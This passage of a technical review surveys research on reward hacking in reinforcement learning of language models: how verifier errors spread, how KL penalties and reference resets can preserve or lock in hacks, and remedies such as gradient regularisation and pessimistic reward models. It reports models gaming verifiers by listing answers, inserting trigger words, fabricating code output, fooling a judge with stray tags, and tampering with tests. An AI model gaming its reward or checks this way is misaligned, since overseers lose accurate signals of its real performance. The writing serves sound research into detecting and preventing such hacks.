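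Now suppose the model sometimes answers 13 to many different problems. Whenever it does, training compares the reward for 13 with the model's average reward on that problem. If the problem accepts 13, the reward is above average and the update makes 13 more likely there. If the problem rejects 13, the update makes it less likely. All the problems use the same parameters, so each update also changes the probability of 13 on other problems. The total push on a wrong answer h at problem x, through this route, is

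the average over all problems x′ of K(x, x′) × π(h | x′) × (r(x′, h) − V(x′)).

Here r is 1 if problem x′ accepts h and 0 if it doesn't, and V is the pass rate on x′. The factor π(h | x′) appears because the model learns more about an answer on problems where it gives that answer more often. K measures how strongly a change to h at x′ carries over to x. It is usually positive, but 13% of the values in the starting models were negative.

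Suppose K and the probability of answering 13 are the same for every problem, and the model passes half the time. Each problem that accepts 13 contributes +0.5, and each one that rejects it contributes −0.5. If four problems accept 13 and 60 reject it, the total is −28, so 13 becomes less likely even on the four problems where it earns full reward. If the counts are reversed, the total is +28 and 13 becomes more likely.

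In this example, the push is upward whenever the fraction of problems that accept the error exceeds the pass rate. The pass rate rises as the model improves, so an upward push can turn downward. An error that 40 of the 64 problems accept gets a total push of +8 at a pass rate of 50%, but −11.2 at 80%.

In a real model, some problems influence the probability of a wrong answer more than others. When 16 problems accepted the same wrong answer, they held 68% of the starting model's total probability for that answer. The problems that rejected the answer therefore pushed its probability down much less than their number would suggest.

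Learning the right answer to one problem does little to reinforce right answers to others, because most problems have different ones. Li and colleagues compared the parameter changes that would raise the probability of each problem's accepted wrong answer. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, these changes had an average similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for right answers, where 1 would mean they all pointed in the same direction. The model can learn the shared wrong answer from every problem at once but has to learn right answers largely one by one, so it can end up favoring the wrong answer even though both get the same reward.

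### When errors shrink and when they grow

Li and colleagues trained the model for 400 steps without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds per experiment. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction from its starting value, in percentage points. Adam and plain SGD are two ways to turn gradients into parameter updates, and the learning rate scales those updates.

| Training method and learning rate | Each error accepted on one problem | One error accepted on all 64 |
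|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO with sampled answers, 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| Plain SGD, 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |

In every row, the hack fraction ended higher when all the problems accepted the same error. Across 11 combinations of method and learning rate, the only exception was a run where training broke down. Whether errors grew or shrank from their starting level also depended on the learning rate. With Adam at 0.01, even errors that only one problem accepted became more common. At 0.001, the small average increase for the shared error came from a few seeds. The ten final hack fractions ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, below the starting value.

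The researchers gave each problem its own copy of the same transformer to test whether shared parameters cause the difference. The hack fraction then barely depended on how many problems accepted the error. When all 64 accepted it, the separate copies reduced the hack fraction by 9 points and answered 95.9% of problems correctly.

They also ruled out the starting model as the whole explanation. In another experiment, they used one starting model that was about equally likely to give the shared error on every problem, and changed only which problems accepted the error. Training suppressed the error even when half the problems accepted it, which fits the mechanism because the pass rate soon rises above one half. When all 64 problems accepted the error, training at the larger learning rate of 0.003 again amplified it strongly.

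The formula captures only part of how the problems affect one another. Li and colleagues compared its predictions with the exact effect of other problems on the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one. The formula predicted the correct direction for 93% of the averages over problems but for only 70% of individual cases. The effects it leaves out, such as what the model learns about multiplication in general, were about as large as the effect it describes.

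### A KL penalty that kept an error alive

The same paper contains the clearest evidence that a KL penalty can preserve an error that training would otherwise remove. Li and colleagues trained with several values of β in the case where the verifier accepts a different wrong answer for each problem. Averaged over ten seeds, the hack fraction fell by 10.4 points and accuracy reached 0.978 without a penalty, while at β = 0.3 the hack fraction did not change and accuracy reached only 0.821. The starting models and the verifier were the same, so the difference comes from the penalty.

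The closed-form optimum predicts almost exactly this accuracy. For the probabilities that the researchers trained the starting model to match, it predicts that at β = 0.3 about 82% of responses will be correct, about 11% will be errors that the verifier accepts, and 7% will be answers that it rejects. Without a penalty, only about 2% were accepted errors and hardly any were rejected. So by this estimate, a little over half of the lost accuracy comes from accepted errors that the penalty preserved. The rest is the usual effect of a strong penalty, which limits improvement on problems the model rarely solved at the start.

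A β of 0.3 is large for a reward that is either 0 or 1, and most of the language-model experiments described earlier used 0.05 or less. At β = 0.05, the penalty pulls the model towards the same proportions of right and wrong passes only a sixth as strongly, so a run of ordinary length may end before the model reaches them. The penalty would then preserve those proportions less well in practice than the formula implies.

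Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the starting model has a better mixture of right and wrong passes than training would reach without the penalty. When only one problem accepts an error, training at a moderate learning rate improves the mixture by itself, and the penalty hinders that improvement. Training can make the mixture far worse when every problem accepts the error. At a learning rate of 0.003, it raised the hack fraction from about 13% to over 70%, so a penalty strong enough to keep the fraction near 13% would have helped.

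If a flaw survives training with a KL penalty, that doesn't show the penalty preserved it, since the errors Zhang reported survived without one. To find out, we need to know what the same model would have done if trained at β = 0.

### Two patches that remove the same number of errors

Which errors a developer fixes can matter as much as how many. Li and colleagues built a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on every problem, one shared by all 64 problems and one unique to each. They then compared a patch that removed the shared error with one that removed all the unique errors. Each patch removed 64 accepted pairs of problem and wrong answer, so measuring the verifier's error rate would not distinguish them.

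After training from the same starting models at a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% with the patch that removed the shared error and 90.9% with the other patch. This 8-point gap grew to 38 points at a learning rate of 0.003, where the shared error spreads quickly. The larger gap varied a lot between seeds, with a 95% interval of 22 to 55 points, but the patch that removed the shared error did better in nine of ten.

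Even with separate parameters for each problem, a control model had a gap of 6 points, because the starting model gave the two kinds of error different probabilities. That difference in probability accounts for most of the 8-point gap but only about 6 of the 38 points, leaving about 32 attributable to the effect of one problem on another.

A developer could not have seen the difference during training. The reward from the patched verifier was at least 0.973 with either patch.

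### Experiments in which errors took over

Larger models have also amplified errors that a verifier accepts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about toy trains. The model sees which trains go east and has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so the model can list the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. A stricter verifier renames the trains before checking, so a list of names fails but a genuine rule still works.

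The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. In the run with the simple verifier, scores under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The simple score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the simple verifier caused the shortcut, although it rests on one run per verifier.

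It is harder to say whether the starting model already used the shortcut. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the released OLMo-3 32B's answers to 1,000 puzzles, but 13 in those of OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning. A model that used the shortcut around 0.3% of the time could still show none in 1,000 attempts, and training in the earlier coding experiments amplified hacks that started below that rate. The shortcut may therefore have been a rare existing behaviour or one that the model found during training.

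In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added errors to a verifier for decimal arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which answered about 20% of the questions correctly at the start and about 90% after training with an accurate verifier. When the verifier also accepted answers that were close to correct, the models learned to give close answers. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly all of their wrong answers. Almost every response then earned full reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from and their accuracy stopped improving.

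In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off below what training with an accurate verifier would have achieved. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the code's output, because in this model the word came with that way of answering. Those answers were usually wrong, so accuracy fell almost to zero.

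Egashira and colleagues then tested many three-word phrases in the same way. Common phrases made accuracy collapse if they tended to appear in wrong answers and level off if they tended to appear in right ones. Rare phrases spread if they tended to appear in right answers and faded if they tended to appear in wrong ones.

Whether an error grows during training depends on how many prompts the verifier accepts it on, how often the model makes it, and what else the model tends to do at the same time. The verifier accepted the fading phrases on every question, yet they became less common. The model rarely used them, so training had few chances to reward them, while it regularly rewarded correct answers that didn't contain them.

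The verifier's overall error rate was again a poor predictor of the models' accuracy after training. A verifier that accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted both, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided verifier teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently, a mistake it can repeat on every question, much like the shared wrong answer in the multiplication task.

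### A possible reconciliation

Li and colleagues propose that the conflicting studies may have used errors that differ in how many tasks they work on. Zhang's false positives are specific to particular tasks, because a program that wrongly passes three tests for one problem is useless on the next. The hack in Countdown-Code, which edits the checking files, works on every puzzle. On this view, training should amplify tampering and leave Zhang's errors unchanged or reduce them. Listing the trains by name would also count as a broad error, since the simple verifier accepts such a list on every puzzle.

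The researchers present this as a hypothesis. Nobody has measured how much of an error's probability falls on prompts where it is accepted, either for Zhang's models or for those trained on Countdown-Code. The researchers' own evidence comes from a two-layer model that gives two-digit answers. They also planted the errors during supervised training, whereas a language model may discover a hack on its own. In the multiplication task, a shared error is always the same two digits, but for a language model it would more often be a shared way of going wrong, such as hardcoding, which looks different in every program and is much harder to measure.

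Zhang's results don't fit the hypothesis perfectly. In the multiplication task, errors accepted on only one problem became rarer at moderate learning rates, but Zhang's errors mostly kept their share. The formula suggests a possible reason. The multiplication model gave each accepted wrong answer at least occasionally on the other 63 problems, so training on those problems made it less likely. A language model would almost never answer one Python task with a faulty solution to another, so training on the other tasks would do little to make that solution rarer. Zhang's errors would then change little in either direction. Li and colleagues suggest testing their idea on the programs that Zhang has released.

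If the hypothesis is right, a KL penalty should preserve narrow errors that training would otherwise have reduced and limit broad errors that training would otherwise have amplified. The larger experiments can't test this because Zhang used no penalty, and neither Helff and colleagues nor Egashira and colleagues report a KL coefficient. Only the multiplication task compares training from the same starting model with and without a penalty.

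## Can the reference policy or the reward be repaired instead?

The two failures near the reference policy require opposite changes to β. Lowering β lets training remove inherited flaws that the reward discourages, but it also reduces the penalty on low-divergence exploits, and raising β does the reverse.

### No single β fixes both failures

The flaw appears in 90% of the reference policy's responses and lowers the reward by 0.1 points, so bringing it below 10% at the closed-form optimum requires a β of at most 0.023. The hack starts at one in 10,000 responses and earns 1 point more than an honest failure, so keeping it below 10% requires a β of at least 0.143. No β meets both conditions. One could only if the hack earned less than about 0.16 points more than an honest failure, instead of 1 point more.

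The optimum depends on the reference policy, β and the proxy reward, and the result of real training also depends on the rule that updates the network. Researchers have tried changing each of these. For example, persona-preserving regularisation keeps the KL penalty but applies it under a different prompt.

### Training without the penalty

Setting β to zero stops the KL penalty from protecting flaws that the reward discourages, even if the reward discourages them only slightly. It does nothing about flaws that don't affect the reward, and Zhang's false positives survived without a KL penalty. It also removes the penalty on every exploit.

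Whether removing the KL penalty helps depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When a fixed rule checked the answers, removing the penalty raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.2% to 52.1%, but barely changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, from 72.4% to 72.9%. They had set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.05 without tuning it, so a weaker penalty might have given the smaller model much of the same gain.

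The result reversed when a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged the answers, even though this judge was given the correct answer. The larger model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty and fell to 1.9% without it. In the runs without a penalty, the smaller model fooled the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

Training can also break down without a penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. At β = 0, training collapsed easily, and the reward for following the answer format fell. A β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With that setting, a two-billion-parameter model improved from 23.3 to 35.4 on a spatial reasoning benchmark, slightly above GPT-4o's 34.0.

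The closed-form optimum doesn't obviously explain why such a small β should matter, since at β = 0.0001 a divergence of 1,000 nats incurs a penalty of only 0.1 points. Liao and colleagues suggest that the task may be unusual. Alternatively, the penalty may matter when every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, because then only the penalty still moves the model, back towards the reference policy.

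A KL penalty can prevent collapse without preventing hacks. At β = 0.0001, the penalty for always using a hack that the reference policy uses once in 10,000 responses is less than 0.001 points. Liao and colleagues saw hacks when they asked the model to write down its observations before answering. It sometimes left that part empty and still received the format reward. After they added a reward for length, the model padded some responses with extra empty tags.

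*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of unusually long training runs, defends the penalty for a different reason, having found that it kept the model's outputs varied and training stable. The researchers think the case for removing it applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning, which need to move far from their starting policy before they reason well.

Removing the penalty saves the computation of running a reference model. To do it safely, developers need to know beforehand that the reward has few errors the model could find.

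### Cleaning the data behind the reference policy

Developers can keep the KL penalty and improve the reference policy. In Countdown-Code, removing about 190 hacks from the fine-tuning examples kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

Partly cleaning the fine-tuning data helps much more with flaws that don't affect the reward than with reward hacks. If the fine-tuned model reproduces the mix of its examples, removing nine in ten examples of a bad behaviour makes that behaviour about ten times rarer in the reference policy. If this reduces a flaw that doesn't affect the reward from 10% to 1% of responses, the flaw stays at 1% after training at any β above zero. For a hack, the same tenfold reduction adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.12 reward points at β = 0.05. With a reward gap of 1, a hack that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% would still appear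 in over 99.99% of responses at the optimum. Cleaning stops a strongly rewarded hack only if it makes the hack so rare that training hardly ever samples it.

To clean the data, developers must be able to recognise a bad example. Khalifa and colleagues could do this exactly, by testing each answer against the original puzzle, but anyone with such a test could also use it to correct the reward. Cleaning has an advantage when the check is slow or expensive, because a person could read the 15,599 fine-tuning examples once but could not read every response that a model samples during reinforcement learning. But cleaning these examples does not remove earlier habits, such as the tendency of base models to agree with a user's opinion.

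### Combining several reference policies

A developer with two reference policies, A and B, can penalise divergence from both. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derive the exact optimum. If A has weight α and B has weight 1 − α, then

π_opt(y | x) is proportional to π_A(y | x)^α × π_B(y | x)^(1 − α) × exp( r(x, y) / β ).

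The two references act as a single reference whose probabilities are a weighted geometric mean of theirs. If either one gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy.

Combining references helps when only one of them has the exploit or flaw. If reference A uses a hack in 1% of responses, reference B uses it in one in a million and the two have equal weights, the combined reference uses it in about one in 10,000. Always hacking then adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence, compared with 4.6 if A were the only reference. A flaw that appears in 90% of A's responses and 10% of B's appears in half of the combined reference's. But a flaw that appears in 90% of both references' responses stays at 90% when they are combined, and some flaws are common to many models. For example, all three base models that Yang and colleagues tested leaned towards the user's opinion.

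In the same way, combining the references weakens skills that only one of them has. If B solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts and A solves it in one in a million, the combined reference solves it in about one in 3,000.

With a forward KL penalty, the combined reference is an ordinary weighted average instead of a geometric mean. It then solves the hard problem 5% of the time, but it also uses the hack in 0.5% of responses instead of 0.01%.

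The paper contains no experiments. It proves how quickly the loss from an imperfect reward model shrinks as the number of human comparisons grows, but it assumes that the comparisons follow the true reward. If raters favour agreement with false beliefs, that preference counts as correct under the theory. In practice, developers would need reference policies with different faults, and they would have to run all of them on each response.

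### Replacing the reference policy during training

*Scaling Up RL* describes reference resets, in which the researchers periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained and restart the optimiser. They do this because the KL term can come to dominate the loss during a long training run, and the model then almost stops changing.

Resetting the reference policy makes flaws rarer if the reward discourages them. As with the repeated rounds described earlier, k rounds have the same optimum as one round at β/k, so a flaw that doesn't affect the reward stays just as common.

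Resets also reduce the KL penalty on hacks, because the new reference policy includes whatever the model has learned so far. The table shows what happens to the one-in-10,000 hack with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.2, if each round reaches its optimum.

| Round | Hack rate in the reference policy | Cost of always hacking | Hack rate after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 9.2 nats | 1.5% |
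| 2 | 1.5% | 4.2 nats | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 0.4 nats | 99.7% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.003 nats | 99.998% |

After three rounds and another reset, the penalty preserves the hack. Suppose the developers now discover it and correct the reward, so that a hack earns no more than an honest failure. The optimal hack rate would return to one in 10,000 with the original reference policy, but it stays at 99.7% with the new one. If the corrected reward scored honest responses one point higher than hacks, the next round would end with 69% hacks, and getting back to the original rate would take three rounds.

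This lock-in follows from the formula, and neither study of resets tested for it. Real runs may also stop well before they reach each round's optimum. Still, a developer who uses resets has good reason to look for hacks before each reset and to keep the earlier reference policies.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than a smaller fixed β, so resets must do more than lower β in steps. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model as the gold standard, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. For the smallest Pythia model, adding a reset every 200 steps raised the share of summaries rated above human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two other models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, and the fourth hardly changed.

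For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed β worked as well as resetting the reference policy. Five rounds with resets at β = 0.3 should have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.06. The two reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold-standard score was much higher with resets. Lowering β step by step while keeping the original reference helped less than resetting.

Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the optimum that training finds. An optimum is flat if small changes to the network's parameters barely lower the reward. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose fast. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's responses. The next round therefore began with a more reliable reward, so they kept training after the reward had stopped rising, which takes many more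 steps.

Their argument for a link between flatness and accuracy starts from the idea that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. If the proxy reward differs sharply between two answers that mean nearly the same thing, for example because one has odd formatting, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Near a flat optimum, the policy should rarely produce such pairs. For a reward model, the researchers prove that

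excess prediction loss ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P.

The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts human choices than the true reward would. P is the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K. L limits how fast the true reward can change with distance, so the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most Lδ, which must be less than K. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry preference probability for a reward difference of z. If Lδ is 0.1 and K is 2, the excess loss is at least about 0.25 × P. If 10% of pairs are like this, it is at least about 0.025, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing.

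The proof that flat optima contain few such pairs assumes continuous actions that vary around an average, but a language model chooses discrete tokens. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two text responses.

Gradient regularisation targets flat optima directly by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the reward's gradient. At each update, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters so that the gradient shrinks. The algorithm reuses the same sampled responses, so the extra computation is small. In one set-up, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

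The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the two kinds of reward described earlier.

| Method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

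Gradient regularisation did best in every column. Part of its lead over the KL penalty may come from the training settings, because the researchers tried a higher learning rate for gradient regularisation but apparently not for the KL penalty. The results for the larger model also come from single runs.

They tuned both methods in a separate test on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 6.4 points with a three-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 points with two smaller ones. Resets had no consistent advantage over the KL penalty in this test, so their success at summarisation may not carry over to other tasks. When they repeated the whole procedure for the middle-sized model, gradient regularisation helped most with weak reward models, and resets did slightly better with the strongest one.

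Gradient regularisation also changed which problems a model learned. On a harder mathematics benchmark, training without regularisation improved accuracy on all groups of questions for 250 steps. Accuracy then kept rising slightly on the easiest fifth of questions but fell on the hardest fifth, from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over the same period.

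The errors in these experiments depended on details such as brackets and tags. An exploit that incurs little KL penalty may be flat, meaning that a small change to the network leaves the reward high. If raters favour agreement, for example, thousands of differently worded endorsements of a false belief all score well. Any working version of a test-tampering trick also earns full marks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat but wrong optimum, although they didn't observe this. They did not test the method on sycophancy or test tampering.

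Nothing ties the model to the reference policy, so training can correct inherited flaws if the reward favours the better response. Developers don't need to know which errors the reward contains, but they must assume those errors are sharp. The gradient grew when hacking began in the judge runs, so its growth may also serve as a warning, though a flat exploit might not trigger it.

### Pessimistic reward models

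Another approach lowers the scores that an exploit would depend on. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) add a step between fitting the reward model and training the policy. They call this step pessimistic fine-tuning, or PET. In each update, an ordinary fine-tuned model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model picks one by best-of-N. PET then adjusts the reward model to reduce

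(average score of the selected responses − average score of a fixed reference policy's responses) + a weight × the error in predicting human comparisons.

The first part lowers the score of whichever response the reward model rates highest. The second part stops the reward model from becoming so pessimistic that it contradicts the human comparisons. A response keeps its high score only if those comparisons support it. Because best-of-N always selects the highest-scoring sample, PET doesn't need to train a separate opponent to search for errors.

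Xu and colleagues tested the method on a one-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. They used a larger language model to compare its summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Preferred to the human summary | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

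Removing the penalty ruined the policy when it was trained with the ordinary reward model, but helped when it was trained with the pessimistic one. On summaries, PET's best result is only 0.6 points above the ordinary method's, which is better evidence that a developer can do without the penalty than that removing it produces a better model. On film reviews, where the model had to write positive text and the researchers could measure the true reward, PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for training with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best other method.

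A good policy with a divergence of 114 also shows that distance from the reference is a poor measure of quality. A penalty strong enough to hold the model near 10 nats would have excluded this policy.

PET searches among responses that a fine-tuned model already gives fairly often, so it is well suited to finding low-divergence exploits. If a hack appears in 1% of responses, 64 samples have a 47% chance of including it. If it appears in one in 10,000, the chance is only 0.6%. However, PET can't correct the raters' own errors. If raters prefer responses that endorse a false belief, lowering the score of those responses makes the reward model worse at predicting the raters' choices, which the second part of the objective penalizes.

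PET's guarantee assumes that some reward model in the class it considers matches the true reward, and that the comparisons cover the behaviour of a good policy. An excellent response may still score low if it is unlike anything in the data. PET could therefore remove an inherited flaw only if the comparisons include better responses and raters prefer them. It also requires an extra round of reward-model training with 64 samples per prompt, and it doesn't apply directly to a test suite, because there are no human comparisons to fit.

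### Repairing a faulty proxy from preferences

Developers often have a proxy reward that is mostly right, such as a test suite with a few loopholes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it. Their method, preference-based reward repair, works in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which they prefer.
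3. Update the correction to fit all the preferences so far, then return to the first step.

Ordinary preference learning can fix a wrongly ranked pair by raising the better run's score or lowering the worse run's. The method favours lowering the worse run's score, because reward hacking usually exploits scores that are too high. It also discourages correcting the scores of runs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Both preferences fade over successive rounds in case the proxy has other kinds of errors.

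Here, people compare the trained policy with the reference policy instead of using a penalty to keep the two close. In further tests, a randomly initialised reference policy also worked.

The researchers tested the method in the four simulated environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. Training on the repaired reward produced a policy better than the reference in all four. It also outperformed training on the uncorrected proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. After the first round of preferences, no competing method did significantly better, including methods that learned a reward from scratch.

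All the preferences came from a simulated rater with access to the true reward, and none of the tasks involved a language model. In the insulin simulator, the final reward worked well over the usual length of training, but performance eventually declined when the researchers trained on it for longer. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof requires error-free preferences and comparisons between all the runs that either policy can produce.

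The loop suits exploits that add little KL divergence, because reviewers examine what the trained policy does, regardless of how far it has moved from the reference policy. A coding team could show a reviewer a run that tampers with the tests next to one that fails honestly, and ask which is better. The reviewer would have to notice the tampering. An inherited flaw is harder to repair this way because it tends to appear in both runs, leaving the reviewer no run without it to choose.

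Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement, which, like a patch to a verifier, corrects the reward for one error that developers already know about. Preference-based repair can find errors that nobody listed in advance, but each round needs new human judgements and another training run.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on low-divergence exploits | Effect on inherited flaws | What developers need in advance | Main cost |
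|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Makes them free | Removes protection from flaws that the reward discourages | A reward that is hard to fool | Possible collapse |
| Clean the fine-tuning data | Helps if the exploit becomes too rare to sample | Reduces them, even if the reward ignores them | A way to recognise bad examples | Checking the data once |
| Combine references | Raises the cost of exploits that only some references use | Dilutes flaws that only some references have | References with different faults | Running every reference, and losing skills that only one has |
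| Reset the reference | Makes them cheaper and can lock them in | Weakens flaws that the reward discourages | Confidence that the current model isn't hacking | Many more training steps |
| Regularise the gradient | Should help if the reward error is sharp | No longer ties the model to them | Reason to think that the errors are sharp | A second gradient calculation per update |
| Use a pessimistic reward | Lowers scores that the comparisons don't support | Helps if raters prefer better responses | Comparisons that cover good behaviour | Extra reward-model training |
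| Repair the proxy from preferences | Corrects exploits that reviewers notice | Little help if both policies share the flaw | A mostly sound proxy and a policy to compare with | New judgements and training in every round |
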